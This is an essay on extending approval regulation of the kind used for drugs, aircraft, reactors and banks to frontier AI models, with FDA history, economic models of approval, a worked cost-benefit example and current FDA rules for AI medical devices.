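# Extending drug and technology regulation to advanced AI

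## How drugs, aircraft, reactors and banks are regulated

Approval regulation is a regime in which a firm must test a product and a public regulator uses the results to decide whether the firm may go on, usually to sale. In the United States a company needs consent of this kind for a new medicine, an airliner or a nuclear reactor, and the founders of a bank need something comparable before they open it. Researchers and lawmakers have proposed rules of the same family for the most capable AI systems. The comparison goes back some way: NTIA's *Food and Drug Regulation* (2024), part of a US Commerce Department report on AI accountability, cites a 2017 law review article by Andrew Tutt called *An FDA for Algorithms*. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), a British discussion paper that draws on interviews with 20 experts, the institute recommends a gate before such models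 reach the market, meaning a point that a firm may not pass without the regulator's consent. (Its template was the US treatment of high-risk medical devices, which differs in places from the treatment of drugs.)

### What a frontier model is, and who makes and sells it

A large AI model is physically a very big file of numbers, called parameters or weights, which together determine how the model responds to an input. The organisation that trains a model, called the developer, runs text, code and images through it on thousands of specialised chips. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. Training takes weeks or months. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, and usually costs over $100 million to train.

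The model from that first run can continue a text but is not much use as a product, so the developer tunes it. Tuning means training the model further on examples of good answers, on ratings of its answers by people or other models, and on tasks with a checkable result, such as code that has to run. This changes what the model can do and what it refuses to do. Tuning usually costs far less than the first run, and developers do it repeatedly, so one expensive training run may produce a series of versions.

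Staff often use a new model for programming or for research on the next model before anyone outside the company sees it. When they release a model to the public, most frontier developers keep the weights on servers they control and offer access through an app or a programming interface, which lets them filter requests and switch a version off. Others publish the weights. Anyone can then run or alter these open-weight models, and the developer can't recall the copies.

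A deployer is an organisation that builds a model into a product or service, whether or not it trained the model. OpenAI trained GPT-4 and built ChatGPT on it, so it was both developer and deployer. A software firm that pays for access to GPT-4 and sells hospitals a tool that summarises patient records is only a deployer. The Ada Lovelace Institute also lists companies that host models for others, such as GitHub and Hugging Face. It stresses that one flaw in a widely used model can spread to every product built on it.

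### One drug through the FDA

Suppose a company has a new pill for high blood pressure. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency responsible for medicines, gets involved well before the pill is ready for sale. The company starts with animal tests, largely to find out what dose is harmful. Before giving the pill to people, it must file an investigational new drug application (IND) containing the animal results, manufacturing information, plans for the human studies and any earlier human data. The IND takes effect 30 days after FDA receives it, unless the agency orders a "clinical hold". According to FDA's *Step 3*, a public guide to clinical research, holds are rare, and the grounds for one include unreasonable risk to the volunteers and unqualified investigators.

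The US government has been trying to speed up this stage. Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026) lists recent draft guidance that would trim animal toxicology studies for some biological drugs. In September, the FDA opened a pilot in which companies prepare their investigational new drug applications (INDs) with research institutions and the agency reviews each part as it arrives (FDA 2026).

Human testing runs in three phases, and the figures here are from FDA's guide. In Phase 1, the company gives the drug to 20 to 100 people, generally healthy volunteers, over several months to learn how much of it the body tolerates and what the immediate side effects are. About 70% of drugs go on to Phase 2, which tests the drug in up to several hundred patients who have the disease and lasts from several months to two years. It yields more safety data and a first indication of benefit, but the groups are too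 small to establish whether the drug works. About a third of drugs go on to Phase 3, which is meant to establish whether the drug works and also produces most of the safety data. It involves 300 to 3,000 patients and lasts one to four years, and 25% to 30% of drugs get past it. Multiplied together, the three rates mean that 6% or 7% of drugs that enter Phase 1 get past Phase 3.

For decades FDA generally wanted two Phase 3 trials with a positive result, because one might be a fluke. At the customary statistical threshold, a useless drug has about a 1 in 40 chance of looking beneficial in a single trial, and about 1 in 1,600 in two independent ones. In February 2026 the agency's leaders announced that one trial would become the default. The change is smaller than it sounds. The Independent's *FDA will drop two-study requirement for new drug approvals* (2026) reports that over the previous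 five years FDA had already approved roughly 60% of first-of-a-kind drugs on one study. It also quotes Janet Woodcock, a former head of FDA's drug centre, as saying that the change would mainly affect drugs for common diseases, which would include our blood pressure pill. Mondaq's *FDA Revises Draft Guidance On Substantial Evidence Of Effectiveness* (2026) summarises the revised draft guidance of June 2026, which still calls for confirmatory evidence alongside the single trial.

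After the trials, the company files a new drug application containing all its data, from animal tests to studies done abroad, plus a proposed label. FDA has 60 days to decide whether the application is complete enough to review. FDA's *Step 4* lists 6 to 10 months for the review itself. Doctors, statisticians, pharmacologists and chemists each examine their own part of the file, inspectors visit trial sites to look for invented or withheld data, and a senior official decides on the team's recommendation. For hard cases, the agency may consult a committee of outside experts, whose advice it usually follows but doesn't have to.

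Every drug has side effects, so "safe" in this decision means that the benefits appear to outweigh the known risks. FDA does not repeat the trials and says it relies on data from the company. The threat of inspection keeps the data trustworthy. The agency has estimated that it inspects clinical investigators about 300 to 400 times a year and finds serious violations in about 3% of those inspections. If the evidence falls short, FDA sends a "complete response letter" explaining why, and the company can fix the problems, ask for a hearing or withdraw.

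If the agency approves a drug, it and the company agree on the wording of the label, which states what the drug is for and how to use it. The approval covers that use. Doctors may prescribe the drug for other uses, but the agency has not found that it works for those uses.

Much about a drug is still unknown when FDA approves it. If a side effect occurs in one user in 10,000, even a large Phase 3 trial in which 3,000 people take the drug has only about a 26% chance of including a single case. Companies therefore run Phase 4 studies on several thousand patients after approval, some because FDA requires them, and the agency collects reports of harm from ordinary use. Follow-up studies matter even more under accelerated approval, a route for drugs that treat serious illnesses lacking a satisfactory treatment. FDA accepts an early laboratory sign, such as a fall in the level of HIV in the blood,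 in place of proof that patients live longer or feel better. The company must keep testing the drug, and FDA can withdraw the approval if later studies don't confirm the first results.

### How the drug rules came about

None of this was in force in 1937, when a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported that customers wanted sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, in liquid form. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) recounts that the company's chief chemist found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as an antifreeze. The company checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not toxicity, and sent out 633 shipments. By the count in *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage* (1995), the mixture killed 105 patients, many of them children with sore throats. Selling an untested poison as medicine was legal,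 so the FDA could seize the stock only because the company had called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol.

The next year, Congress passed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which required manufacturers to show FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it. *Part II*, a chapter of FDA's own history, calls this pre-market approval, but an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless FDA intervened.

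The weakness of that arrangement showed in 1960, when the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that doctors abroad were prescribing for morning sickness. Frances Kelsey, a newly hired FDA medical officer, rejected the thin safety data despite pressure from the firm. In 1961 foreign health officials linked the drug to severe limb defects in newborns. The Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* counts more than ten thousand birth defects worldwide. Kelsey had kept thalidomide off the US market, but Merrell had distributed it to nearly 20,000 people in the US without approval or FDA's knowledge. FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations* records 17 American cases of birth defects.

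Clarke's *50 Years* explains that the Kefauver-Harris Amendments of October 1962 required FDA to approve a new drug explicitly, whereas previously the agency's silence had been enough. Manufacturers now had to prove that a drug worked as well as that it was safe. The law also brought closer supervision of human trials and required manufacturers to report harms. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, at first over prices, and his bill had stalled until the thalidomide scandal carried it through. The scandal was about safety rather than efficacy, but a later review supported the efficacy rule. Outside experts and then FDA reviewed the drugs approved on safety alone between 1938 and 1962, and the agency concluded that about a third of them were ineffective.

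### Aircraft, reactors and banks

An aircraft needs several permissions from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A type certificate covers the design. GlobalSpec's *Airworthiness* defines it as the authority's statement that the applicant has shown the design to comply with all applicable requirements, and adds that it does not authorise anyone to fly. Each individual aircraft needs an airworthiness certificate before it can fly. A manufacturer that wants to produce copies also needs a production certificate, which the FAA grants after auditing its quality system. According to the FAA's *Production Certificates*, the manufacturer can then obtain airworthiness certificates for new copies without further proof. The FAA's *How it Works* describes seven phases in which the manufacturer and regulator share the work, so the applicant knows early on which standards the design must meet. The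 FAA must separately approve any major change to the design. It can also withdraw permission quickly, as it did in March 2019, when it grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviews a reactor's site as well as its design. Under its older rules, a company can get a construction permit first and an operating licence later, or a single licence that combines the two, in which case the plant must still pass set inspections and tests before it starts up. Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026) describes both routes as largely tailored to the big water-cooled plants now running. In March 2026 the NRC issued a third route, called Part 53, for newer designs. Companies can also get some approvals in advance. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) lists early site permits, design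 approvals and manufacturing licences among the options. In May 2025, for example, NRC staff approved a small reactor design by NuScale, which lets applicants rely on that design in later applications but does not permit anyone to build the reactor.

A bank charter is permission for a firm to operate as a bank. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency charters national banks, and the states charter others. A bank's founders submit a business plan, evidence of capital and the records of the people who will run it. The chartering authority judges whether the firm is likely to be sound, but does not approve individual loans. Most of the supervision comes after the charter is granted. Examiners go through the bank's books and assess its managers, typically every 12 to 18 months, for as long as it is open. When a bank fails, its chartering authority closes it and normally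 appoints the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures deposits, as receiver. California's regulator did this to Silicon Valley Bank on 10 March 2023, two days after the bank announced a large loss on its investments.

### Four kinds of permission

People use "approval" and "licence" loosely. Here, approval means a regulator's consent to one product, based on evidence about it, as with a blood pressure pill. A licence permits an organisation to carry on an activity, as a bank charter does. Reactor licences have features of both, since they name a company, a design and a site. In a conformity assessment, the maker or an outside body checks that a product meets set standards before sale, and no public authority has to approve it. A toy maker in the European Union, for example, can usually test a toy against the European safety standards itself, sign a declaration and apply the CE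 mark. Notification only requires a company to inform the regulator. An American company that sells a dietary supplement with a claim such as "supports joint health" must inform FDA within 30 days of bringing it to market, but need not wait for a reply.

Official names can mislead. Most medical devices of moderate risk go through what US law calls "premarket notification", but NTIA points out that the process includes FDA review, and in practice the maker has to wait for clearance. The IND also combines notification with approval. The company must wait 30 days and may then proceed unless the FDA has objected, and much the same rule applied to drug sales between 1938 and 1962. For any AI proposal, it is therefore worth checking what happens if the regulator does nothing.

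The table sets the four regimes side by side.

| | What the permission covers | When the firm needs it | Whose evidence | How the firm loses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **New drug** | A product, for a stated use | Before human trials, and again before sale | The company's own studies, which FDA reviews and spot-checks | FDA withdraws approval, for instance when follow-up studies fail |
| **Aircraft** | A design, then a production system, then each aircraft | Before series production and before flight | The manufacturer's tests and analyses, with the FAA involved throughout | The FAA suspends or revokes a certificate, or grounds the type |
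| **Reactor** | A company running a given design at a given site | Before construction and before operation | The applicant's safety analysis, which NRC staff review | The NRC suspends or revokes the licence, or orders a shutdown |
| **Bank** | A firm | Before it opens, with examinations ever after | The founders' plan and capital at first, later the examiners' own findings | The chartering authority closes the bank and appoints a receiver |

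## Approval regulation and the cost of waiting for it

The FDA can require the company to test the blood pressure pill and can refuse to let the company sell it. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) bases its definition of approval regulation on these two powers. (Carpenter is a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of drug regulation.) Under this definition, the regulator bases its veto on the test results and can block any later step, not only a sale, so a government could veto a large training run before it starts.

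### Why testing and the veto need each other

An approval regulator needs both test results and the power to refuse. Without test results, it has to guess, whether it lets everything through, blocks everything or goes by the firm's reputation. If it can demand tests but can't refuse approval, the firm can see a bad result and release the product anyway.

Something similar happens with drugs already on sale. When the FDA approves a drug, the company often promises further studies, but by then it already has permission to sell the drug. Carpenter and Ezell cite a count of 85 such promises for drugs approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled 26 and submitted another 8 for FDA review.

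The FDA's veto also improves the trials. A company that needs the FDA to accept its results will run its trials by the FDA's rules. Without the veto, the agency could publish the same rules only as advice, and companies could ignore them.

Other kinds of regulation lack mandatory testing, the power to keep products off the market, or both. A city that caps the number of taxis keeps firms out of the market without testing their cars. Disclosure rules can produce test results that nobody has the power to act on. For example, President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers of certain large models to report safety test results to the government but gave officials no power to stop a release. Under liability, a firm can release what it likes but must pay if a court finds that it caused harm. This deters a firm only up to what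 it can afford to pay, which may be far less than the damage from the worst AI accidents people fear. Carpenter and Ezell treat these kinds of regulation as compatible with approval, since drug companies are subject to all of them at once.

### What a gate does to firms

Firms test more under approval regulation than they would choose to, because the regulator's standard is usually higher than their own. Carpenter and Ezell point out that most of the cost comes from these tests rather than from the agency's decision.

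Firms also have a long-run reason to behave well. A drug company makes more money from its newest drugs than from its old ones, partly because patents expire, so even a rich company depends on future approvals. A good reputation with the regulator makes approval more likely and can shorten the wait. Frontier developers would probably feel the same pressure, since they also depend on their latest products for revenue. The pressure would be weaker for a company that is about to run out of money, or one that plans to publish a single set of weights and nothing after it.

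The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) also argues, drawing on the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, that people knew little about how drugs worked before an agency demanded evidence. A company has little reason of its own to study whether its drug damages the liver, because the research is expensive, the answer may hurt sales, and competitors can learn from it for free. Once the company can't sell the drug without the research, it pays for it, and doctors, insurers and other researchers benefit from the findings.

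The AI Now Institute thinks that AI today resembles the drug industry before the FDA, with companies having good reasons to keep quiet about how their systems work. It doubts that fines will change this, because large technology companies can budget for them. It also thinks a regulator's power peaks just before a product enters the market and drops sharply afterwards, which fits the record of the 2008 promises. But requiring approval can't by itself create the science needed to judge a product. Carpenter and Ezell stress that the FDA's standards developed alongside pharmacology and trial design, and that cancer researchers outside the agency did much to shape its idea of testing in phases.

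### A worked example

An invented example helps show what determines whether an approval gate does more good than harm. Suppose that each model release brings society a benefit of 10, in arbitrary units, but that 2% of models are dangerous and also do harm of 1,000. If developers release every model untested, the average release is worth 10 − 20 = −10, so it would be better to release nothing.

Now suppose a regulator requires a test that catches 80% of dangerous models and passes 90% of safe ones, and that the delay reduces the value by 1 per model. Out of 1,000 models, 980 are safe, and 882 of these pass. The other 20 are dangerous, and 4 of these pass. Developers therefore release 88.6% of the models. Averaged over all 1,000 models, the releases bring a benefit of 8.86 and the four dangerous ones do a harm of 4, so the policy is worth 8.86 − 4 − 1 = 3.86 per model.

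If the test catches only half of the dangerous models, ten of them get through, and the policy is worth 8.92 − 10 − 1 = −2.08. That is better than releasing everything untested but worse than releasing nothing. The policy breaks even at a detection rate of about 60%.

| Policy | Value if 2% of models are dangerous | Value if 0.1% are dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Release nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Release everything untested | −10 | 9 |
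| Require a test that catches 80% | 3.86 | 7.8 |
| Require a test that catches 50% | −2.08 | 7.5 |

The second column of values shows why people who agree about the tests can still disagree about requiring approval. If only one model in a thousand is dangerous, untested release is worth 9, and requiring even the better test, the 80% one, lowers this to about 7.8. The test prevents harm worth only 0.8, while the delay reduces the value by 1 and wrongly blocking safe models reduces it by about 1 more. With these numbers, the 80% test is better than untested release if more than about 1 model in 400 is dangerous.

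At the 2% level, false alarms matter less than missed dangers. A test that never blocked a safe model would add about 1 to the policy's value, while raising detection from 80% to 90% would add about 2. A later section discusses whether real evaluations come close to 80%.

Nobody knows the true figures for advanced AI, including those for its benefits. The AI Now Institute complains that policymakers have concentrated on risk and rarely asked for proof that AI systems work. The FDA requires evidence of both safety and effectiveness, because it can't weigh a side effect against a benefit that nobody has measured.

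### How firms choose what to submit

The example treats the share of dangerous models as fixed, but an approval requirement will change which products firms bring to the regulator. *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (Carpenter and Ting) models this as a game between a firm and a regulator. The firm starts out knowing more than the regulator about its product's quality. At each stage it can apply for approval, give up, or run another experiment, which costs money and is public. The regulator can only accept or reject an application, and it has a higher standard than the firm.

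In the model, firms with the most promising products tend to apply first, while the others keep testing or drop out. The regulator can deter firms from submitting the worst products. It has much more trouble with products just below its standard, because their makers behave like the makers of products just above it.

The regulator's mistakes also depend on the size of the firm. After a short period of testing, the regulator is more likely to approve a bad product from a large firm, which can test cheaply, while after a long period it is more likely to approve one from a small firm. A small firm that keeps paying for expensive experiments seems to have a good product, and the regulator sometimes trusts it too much. Carpenter and Ting found consistent support for these predictions in about 25 years of FDA decisions, although the data are observational.

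*Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) compares three ways of dividing control over approval between a firm and a regulator. In the model, the firm pays for research bit by bit, everyone sees the results, and the firm gains from approval whether the product is good or bad. In the first arrangement, the firm decides when to stop testing and makes a take-it-or-leave-it request for approval, roughly as in the early drug market. In the second, the regulator can keep asking for more evidence without saying in advance how much is enough. In the third, the regulator commits to a standard before the research begins, as Henry and Ottaviani think the FDA could after 1962.

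Regulators and firms both do better when the regulator commits to an approval standard in advance than when it leaves the standard open. A regulator that doesn't pay for research tends to ask for too much of it. Firms expect this and abandon products early, including some good ones. When the regulator has to set its standard beforehand, its best choice is a more lenient one, which keeps firms testing for longer.

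In this model, whether approval regulation is better for society than leaving the firm in charge depends on the cost of research and delay. If both cost nothing, a standard the regulator commits to leads to no mistakes, while leaving the firm in charge lets through too many harmful products. When either is costly enough, society does better with the firm in charge. Firms always give up research too early, but they do so least when they have control. The regulator's standard also becomes too strict, because the regulator ignores what the firm gains from approval.

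I don't think this result carries over easily to frontier models. Even when the firm is in charge, a patient who would suffer from a bad drug, or a doctor acting for the patient, can still turn it down. A company that buys access to an AI model has much less reason to refuse it over the risk that another customer might use it to attack a power station.

### The drug lag

A regulator can approve something harmful, or it can reject or delay something good. Carpenter and Ting give an example of each. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, after a trial showed that it doubled the rate of heart attacks and strokes. In a controversial memo, an FDA epidemiologist suggested that using Vioxx instead of similar drugs had caused 27,000 to 55,000 deaths in about five years. Their example of delay is beta-blockers, a class of heart drugs that reached American patients late. The pharmacologist William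 Wardell estimated that the late arrival of one of them caused more than 10,000 American deaths a year. Carpenter and Ting find this estimate plausible, but they note that no rigorous statistics supported it and that they knew of no replication.

Critics called the slow arrival of new drugs in America after 1962 the "drug lag". The best-known estimate of its cost is in the economist Sam Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). Peltzman counted new chemical entities, meaning drugs made from a single compound that nobody had sold before. Companies introduced 41.5 of these a year between 1951 and 1962, and 16.1 a year between 1963 and 1970. To estimate how much of the fall was due to the 1962 amendments, he fitted a statistical model to the 15 years up to 1962, with prescription numbers and spending on doctors as the main predictors. The model implied that companies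 would have introduced about 41 drugs a year without the amendments, and he attributed the whole gap of about 25 a year to them.

The 1962 amendments were meant to stop companies from selling drugs that didn't work, so Peltzman tested whether the missing drugs would have been ineffective. He reasoned that if doctors had been misled into prescribing ineffective drugs before 1962, sales of those drugs should have dropped as doctors gained experience with them. On average they didn't. Nor were the experts who listed the drugs California and Illinois would pay for under their public assistance programmes more likely to include a drug from after the amendments than one from before. Peltzman concluded that the law had cost consumers $330 million to $400 million a year on balance, about as much as a 5% to 10% tax on prescriptions. He told readers to treat these figures as orders of magnitude, and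 he left the law's effects on safety out of the paper.

In *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas agree with Peltzman that innovation fell, but object that he blames the law for everything his model can't explain. Companies may have used up the easier discoveries in the 1950s. Thalidomide may have made companies and doctors more cautious even without the law. Toxicology had also improved, so companies might have run longer and more expensive tests anyway.

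British drug companies worked under very different rules from American ones but were otherwise similar, which makes Britain a useful comparison. According to figures from Wardell that Peltzman cites, the United States introduced 1.13 times as many new compounds as Britain in 1960–61, but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71. A shortage of discoveries should have affected both countries, and so should the reaction to thalidomide, which had been sold in Britain. So I find it hard to believe that the amendments had little effect. The size of the effect is less certain, since the comparison with Britain implies that American introductions fell to 46% of what they would otherwise have been, while the statistical model implies 34%.

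The claim that the lost drugs were nearly all useful is weaker. It assumes that doctors learn from experience which drugs work. In *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, a 1977 review of the debate, Seidman points out that doctors can't learn much this way without large controlled experiments. If so, steady sales might only show that doctors kept prescribing drugs that didn't work. The FDA later judged about a third of the drugs approved between 1938 and 1962 ineffective, which suggests that many doctors did. Peltzman's finding and the FDA's may be partly compatible, since Peltzman concentrated on new compounds and most new products in those years were combinations or copies of older ones.

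Drug development became more expensive. Grabowski and colleagues cite an estimate that the cost per new compound rose from $1.2 million in 1962 to $11.5 million in 1972, though regulation did not cause all of the increase. Seidman reports that the drug company Parke-Davis sent the FDA 27 pages about a new product in 1938 and over 72,000 pages about another in 1968. Grabowski and Vernon found in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs* that innovation became more concentrated in large multinational firms. This history is relevant to concerns that AI rules would entrench the biggest developers.

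*Peltzman Revisited*, a more recent working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, looks at two cases in which the FDA lowered a barrier. After Congress renewed the fee programme for generic drugs in 2017 and entry became easier, more manufacturers entered the market and prices fell. This discouraged some innovation, but consumers gained more than they lost. The paper also finds that faster approval of Covid vaccines in 2020 brought unprecedented net benefits. Companies had still tested those vaccines on tens of thousands of volunteers before the first American authorisations, so the vaccine case is better evidence for speeding up approval than for removing the requirement.

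### Short-lived models and permanent harm

Delay matters more for AI partly because models go out of date so quickly. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, a preview of o1 in September 2024, o3 in April 2025 and GPT-5 in August 2025, at gaps of four to seven months. The FDA's guide lists 6 to 10 months for reviewing a drug application, which follows years of trials. On the same timetable, a developer would often have a successor ready before the regulator had decided on the first model.

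In the worked example, suppose a model delivers its benefit of 10 evenly over ten months, after which a better one replaces it. A loss of 1 from delay then corresponds to a review of about one month. A review of about five months would cancel out the whole value of the gate, even with the 80% test. This overstates the loss, because a rule that delayed every model equally would leave users a few months behind rather than without a model. Still, an AI regulator probably couldn't copy the FDA's timetable. It might not need to, since developers can run many tests on computers without waiting months to see what happens to patients.

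Slow approval of AI could also lead to deaths. Carpenter and Ezell note that AI already plays an important role in drug development, so delaying a capable model might delay a treatment. The policy analysts Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, whom the AI Now Institute quotes, raise a broader economic concern, warning that pre-market approval would lead to stagnation and make America lose its technological lead. People would also still want a model that the regulator had blocked, and some would turn to models it can't control, which may be less safe than the one it is delaying.

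The best argument for waiting is that some AI harms may be impossible to undo. In 1937 the FDA could at least seize the bottles of Elixir Sulfanilamide that nobody had drunk. A developer can't take back published or stolen model weights, and nobody can recall a virus built with a model's help once it has been released.

If regulators could always withdraw a dangerous model after it had done a tenth of its harm, the harm would be 100 instead of 1,000. With 2% of models dangerous, untested release would then be worth about 8, and the 80% test would reduce this to about 7.5, so requiring approval would no longer be worthwhile. In the original example, it is worthwhile almost entirely because a release can't be reversed.

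This argument faces two objections. Delay can also cause irreversible harm, as when a patient dies before a treatment becomes available. And if we may assume any harm we can imagine, we can justify any approval requirement, because a large enough harm will outweigh every other consideration. Carpenter and Ezell similarly argue that being able to imagine the end of the world doesn't show that the most restrictive rule is right. Regulators would also have to consider how people would respond to a disaster as it unfolded.

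### What has to be true for approval to work

Approval regulation suits drugs partly because of the characteristics of drugs and drug companies. Carpenter and Ezell list six conditions that make approval suitable and ask how far frontier AI meets them.

- There must be an identifiable product. The FDA approves a molecule, and it stays the same molecule. Developers and deployers keep altering models, so it is hard to say when one becomes a new product.
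- There must be identifiable firms. The companies that train frontier models are well known, at least for now. The many organisations that adapt and deploy them are harder to keep track of.
- Tests must be able to measure the risk. Toxicologists know to look for liver damage, and they have enough data to estimate how likely it is. Nobody has comparable statistics for an AI catastrophe.
- The regulator must be able to see that testing takes place. Drug trials involve hospitals and outside scientists, and the company must file with the FDA before it starts. An AI developer can test a model in private and keep the results.
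- Development must be visible as well. It is difficult to sell an unapproved medicine on a large scale when insurers won't pay for it. A big training run uses so much computing power that the supplier may notice it, but a small modification is easy to miss.
- The industry needs a suitable structure. It helps to have a manageable number of firms, and professionals such as doctors who control how people use the product. Frontier AI may stay in the hands of a few companies because training is so expensive, but cheaper methods could change that, and it has no real counterpart to the prescribing doctor.

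They see the main obstacles as enforcing rigorous tests and limits on development, and the lack of established warning signs for catastrophic risk. But they say explicitly that they have not shown approval regulation for AI to be impossible. Regulation itself helps create some of the conditions it depends on. Drug trials, for instance, are easy to observe because the law requires companies to register them. Governments could try to create similar conditions for AI, and the industry might also develop in a way that helps.

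Carpenter and Ezell suggest starting with lighter rules, such as registration and reporting, and learning from them. The United States took a similar path with drugs. The 1906 Act let the government act against medicines only once they were on the market, and the modern system took decades and several disasters to develop. Carpenter and Ezell admit that with AI, it may be hard to recover if the most severe risks materialise while regulators are still learning.

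## Where existing product law already covers AI

Some AI products already need a regulator's authorisation before they can be sold. The FDA authorised its first AI-enabled medical device in 1995, under amendments that Congress passed in 1976 with physical objects such as catheters and leg braces in mind. The European Union has since extended its product-safety law to cover AI, and China has extended its rules for internet services to cover it too.

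### Intended use

The FDA's authority over software depends on what the software is for. Roughly, US law counts a product as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease and it isn't a drug. Software can qualify even if it isn't part of a machine. The FDA determines the intended use largely from what the company says in its labels and advertising, so two companies can sell nearly identical programs and only one may need the FDA's consent.

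In 2016, Congress removed several kinds of software from the definition of a medical device. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) lists administrative software for hospitals, patient records, programs that store or display certain data, and programs that encourage a healthy lifestyle and are unrelated to disease. Congress also excluded some software that advises health professionals, if they can check the basis for the advice themselves. The FDA may therefore have no authority over a program that recommends an antibiotic to a doctor and shows the guideline behind its recommendation, but it does have authority over a program that reads a scan and reports a tumour.

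### Three routes to market

US law sorts medical devices into three classes by risk, and most AI devices belong to the middle one. Their makers usually submit a 510(k) "premarket notification", which in practice means waiting for clearance. The company has to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale, called the predicate. If a low- or moderate-risk device has no predicate, the company can make a De Novo request, and a device authorized this way can serve as a predicate for others. High-risk devices need premarket approval, the route closest to drug approval.

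*The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) counts 1,614 devices on the FDA's list in September 2026, 1,230 of them in radiology.

| Route | What the company has to show | AI devices | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **510(k)** | Substantial equivalence to a device already on the market | 1,553 | 96.2% |
| **De Novo** | That a new kind of device is safe and effective enough under the controls for its risk class | 40 | 2.5% |
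| **Premarket approval** | Safety and effectiveness, with clinical evidence | 21 | 1.3% |

Most companies with FDA-authorized AI medical devices appear to be new to the authorization process. GigHz's *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026), a press release about a study by the firm's founder, reports that 502 of the 740 companies on the FDA's list at the end of 2025 had only one device there.

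Kim (2026) argues in *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI* that the 510(k) route doesn't work for AI. Judging a new device by its equivalence to an existing one makes some sense for two catheters of the same shape and material. But two programs that look for the same disease may have learned from different patients and make different mistakes, so the first program's record is weak evidence of how the second will perform. Kim would consider moving medical AI to the FDA's drug centre or creating a new centre for it.

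Kim also overstates when describing 510(k) as designed to eliminate safety and efficacy testing. The FDA compares performance as well as purpose, and the maker of a scan reader normally has to submit the program's results on a set of scans. But the maker can usually skip a trial showing that patients do better when doctors use the program.

*How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu et al., 2021) reviewed the FDA's summaries for 130 AI devices and found that the makers of 126 had tested them only retrospectively, on data that hospitals had already collected. Such tests can show that a program spots a tumour, but not whether a busy radiologist will notice the alert or come to rely on it too much. *Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated* (Chouffani El Fassi et al., 2024) searched for published clinical validation of 521 devices and found none for 226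 of them, about 43%, and randomised trials for only 22.

The FDA may have seen evidence that these figures miss, because companies give it data they never publish. Thin evidence is also less worrying when a radiologist reads every scan anyway. But most of the AI the FDA has authorised went through a much lighter process than drugs do, so the long list of authorised devices is weak evidence that drug-style approval works for AI.

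### A device that its maker updates twice

The FDA's device rules are designed for products that stay much the same after the agency reviews them. A manufacturer generally has to file again before changing a device in a way that matters for safety. This is awkward for AI because a company can retrain a program whenever it has better data.

A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA approve some changes to a device in advance, so the manufacturer doesn't need a new review when it makes them. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) traces the first such plans to 2020, and Congress gave the FDA explicit authority for them in 2022.

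Suppose a company applies for 510(k) clearance for a program that flags possible bleeding on brain scans so that a radiologist looks at those scans first. The application includes a plan with three parts. In the first, the company lists the changes it may make, which here means retraining the program on images from more brands of scanner. In the second, it describes how it will test each new version. It will set aside 1,000 scans, 200 of which show a bleed, and never use them for training. A new version must find at least 184 of the 200 bleeds (92%) and raise false alarms on no more than 64 of the other 800 scans (8%). In the third, the company explains why the benefits of these changes outweigh the risks. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device and clears both.

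A year later, several hospitals buy a new brand of scanner, and the company retrains the program on images from it. The new version finds 189 of the bleeds and raises 56 false alarms, so it passes. The company records the results, updates the label, tells its customers what has changed and releases the new version without asking the FDA again. If the program had found only 180 bleeds, the plan would not have covered the release.

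The company then wants the program to flag skull fractures too. The plan doesn't mention fractures, and adding them would change what the device is for. The company therefore needs a new clearance, with new evidence, however well this second update does in tests. It can include a new plan in its application for that clearance.

In effect, the FDA has approved a range of future versions, along with the test for which ones qualify. This depends on the device having one narrow job and a score that measures how well it does that job. A later section covers whether a frontier developer could write such a plan.

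### Assessing generative AI like a clinician

By September 2026 the FDA had not authorised any generative AI devices, but it had given some "breakthrough" status, which gets a company more help from the agency during development but not permission to sell. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA gave this status in 2026 to two programs that draft reports on chest X-rays for a radiologist to review. The Congressional Research Service also lists a patient-facing application from RecovryAI.

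The brain-scan program takes one kind of input and gives one kind of answer, so its maker can test it on a representative sample, but a medical chatbot has to handle anything a patient might type. In a discussion paper on this problem, published in August 2026, the FDA's device centre admitted that the range of inputs and outputs may be too large for testing on a representative sample (quoted in Eglovitch 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*).

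The paper starts by rating risk on two scales. One is how independently the software acts, from giving information, to telling the user what to do, to acting by itself. The other is how much harm a wrong answer could do. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) contrasts a program that gives someone a risk score for future heart trouble with one that tells a patient to go to the emergency room. The FDA is also considering whether software for patients is riskier than software for doctors, since patients are less able to spot a bad answer.

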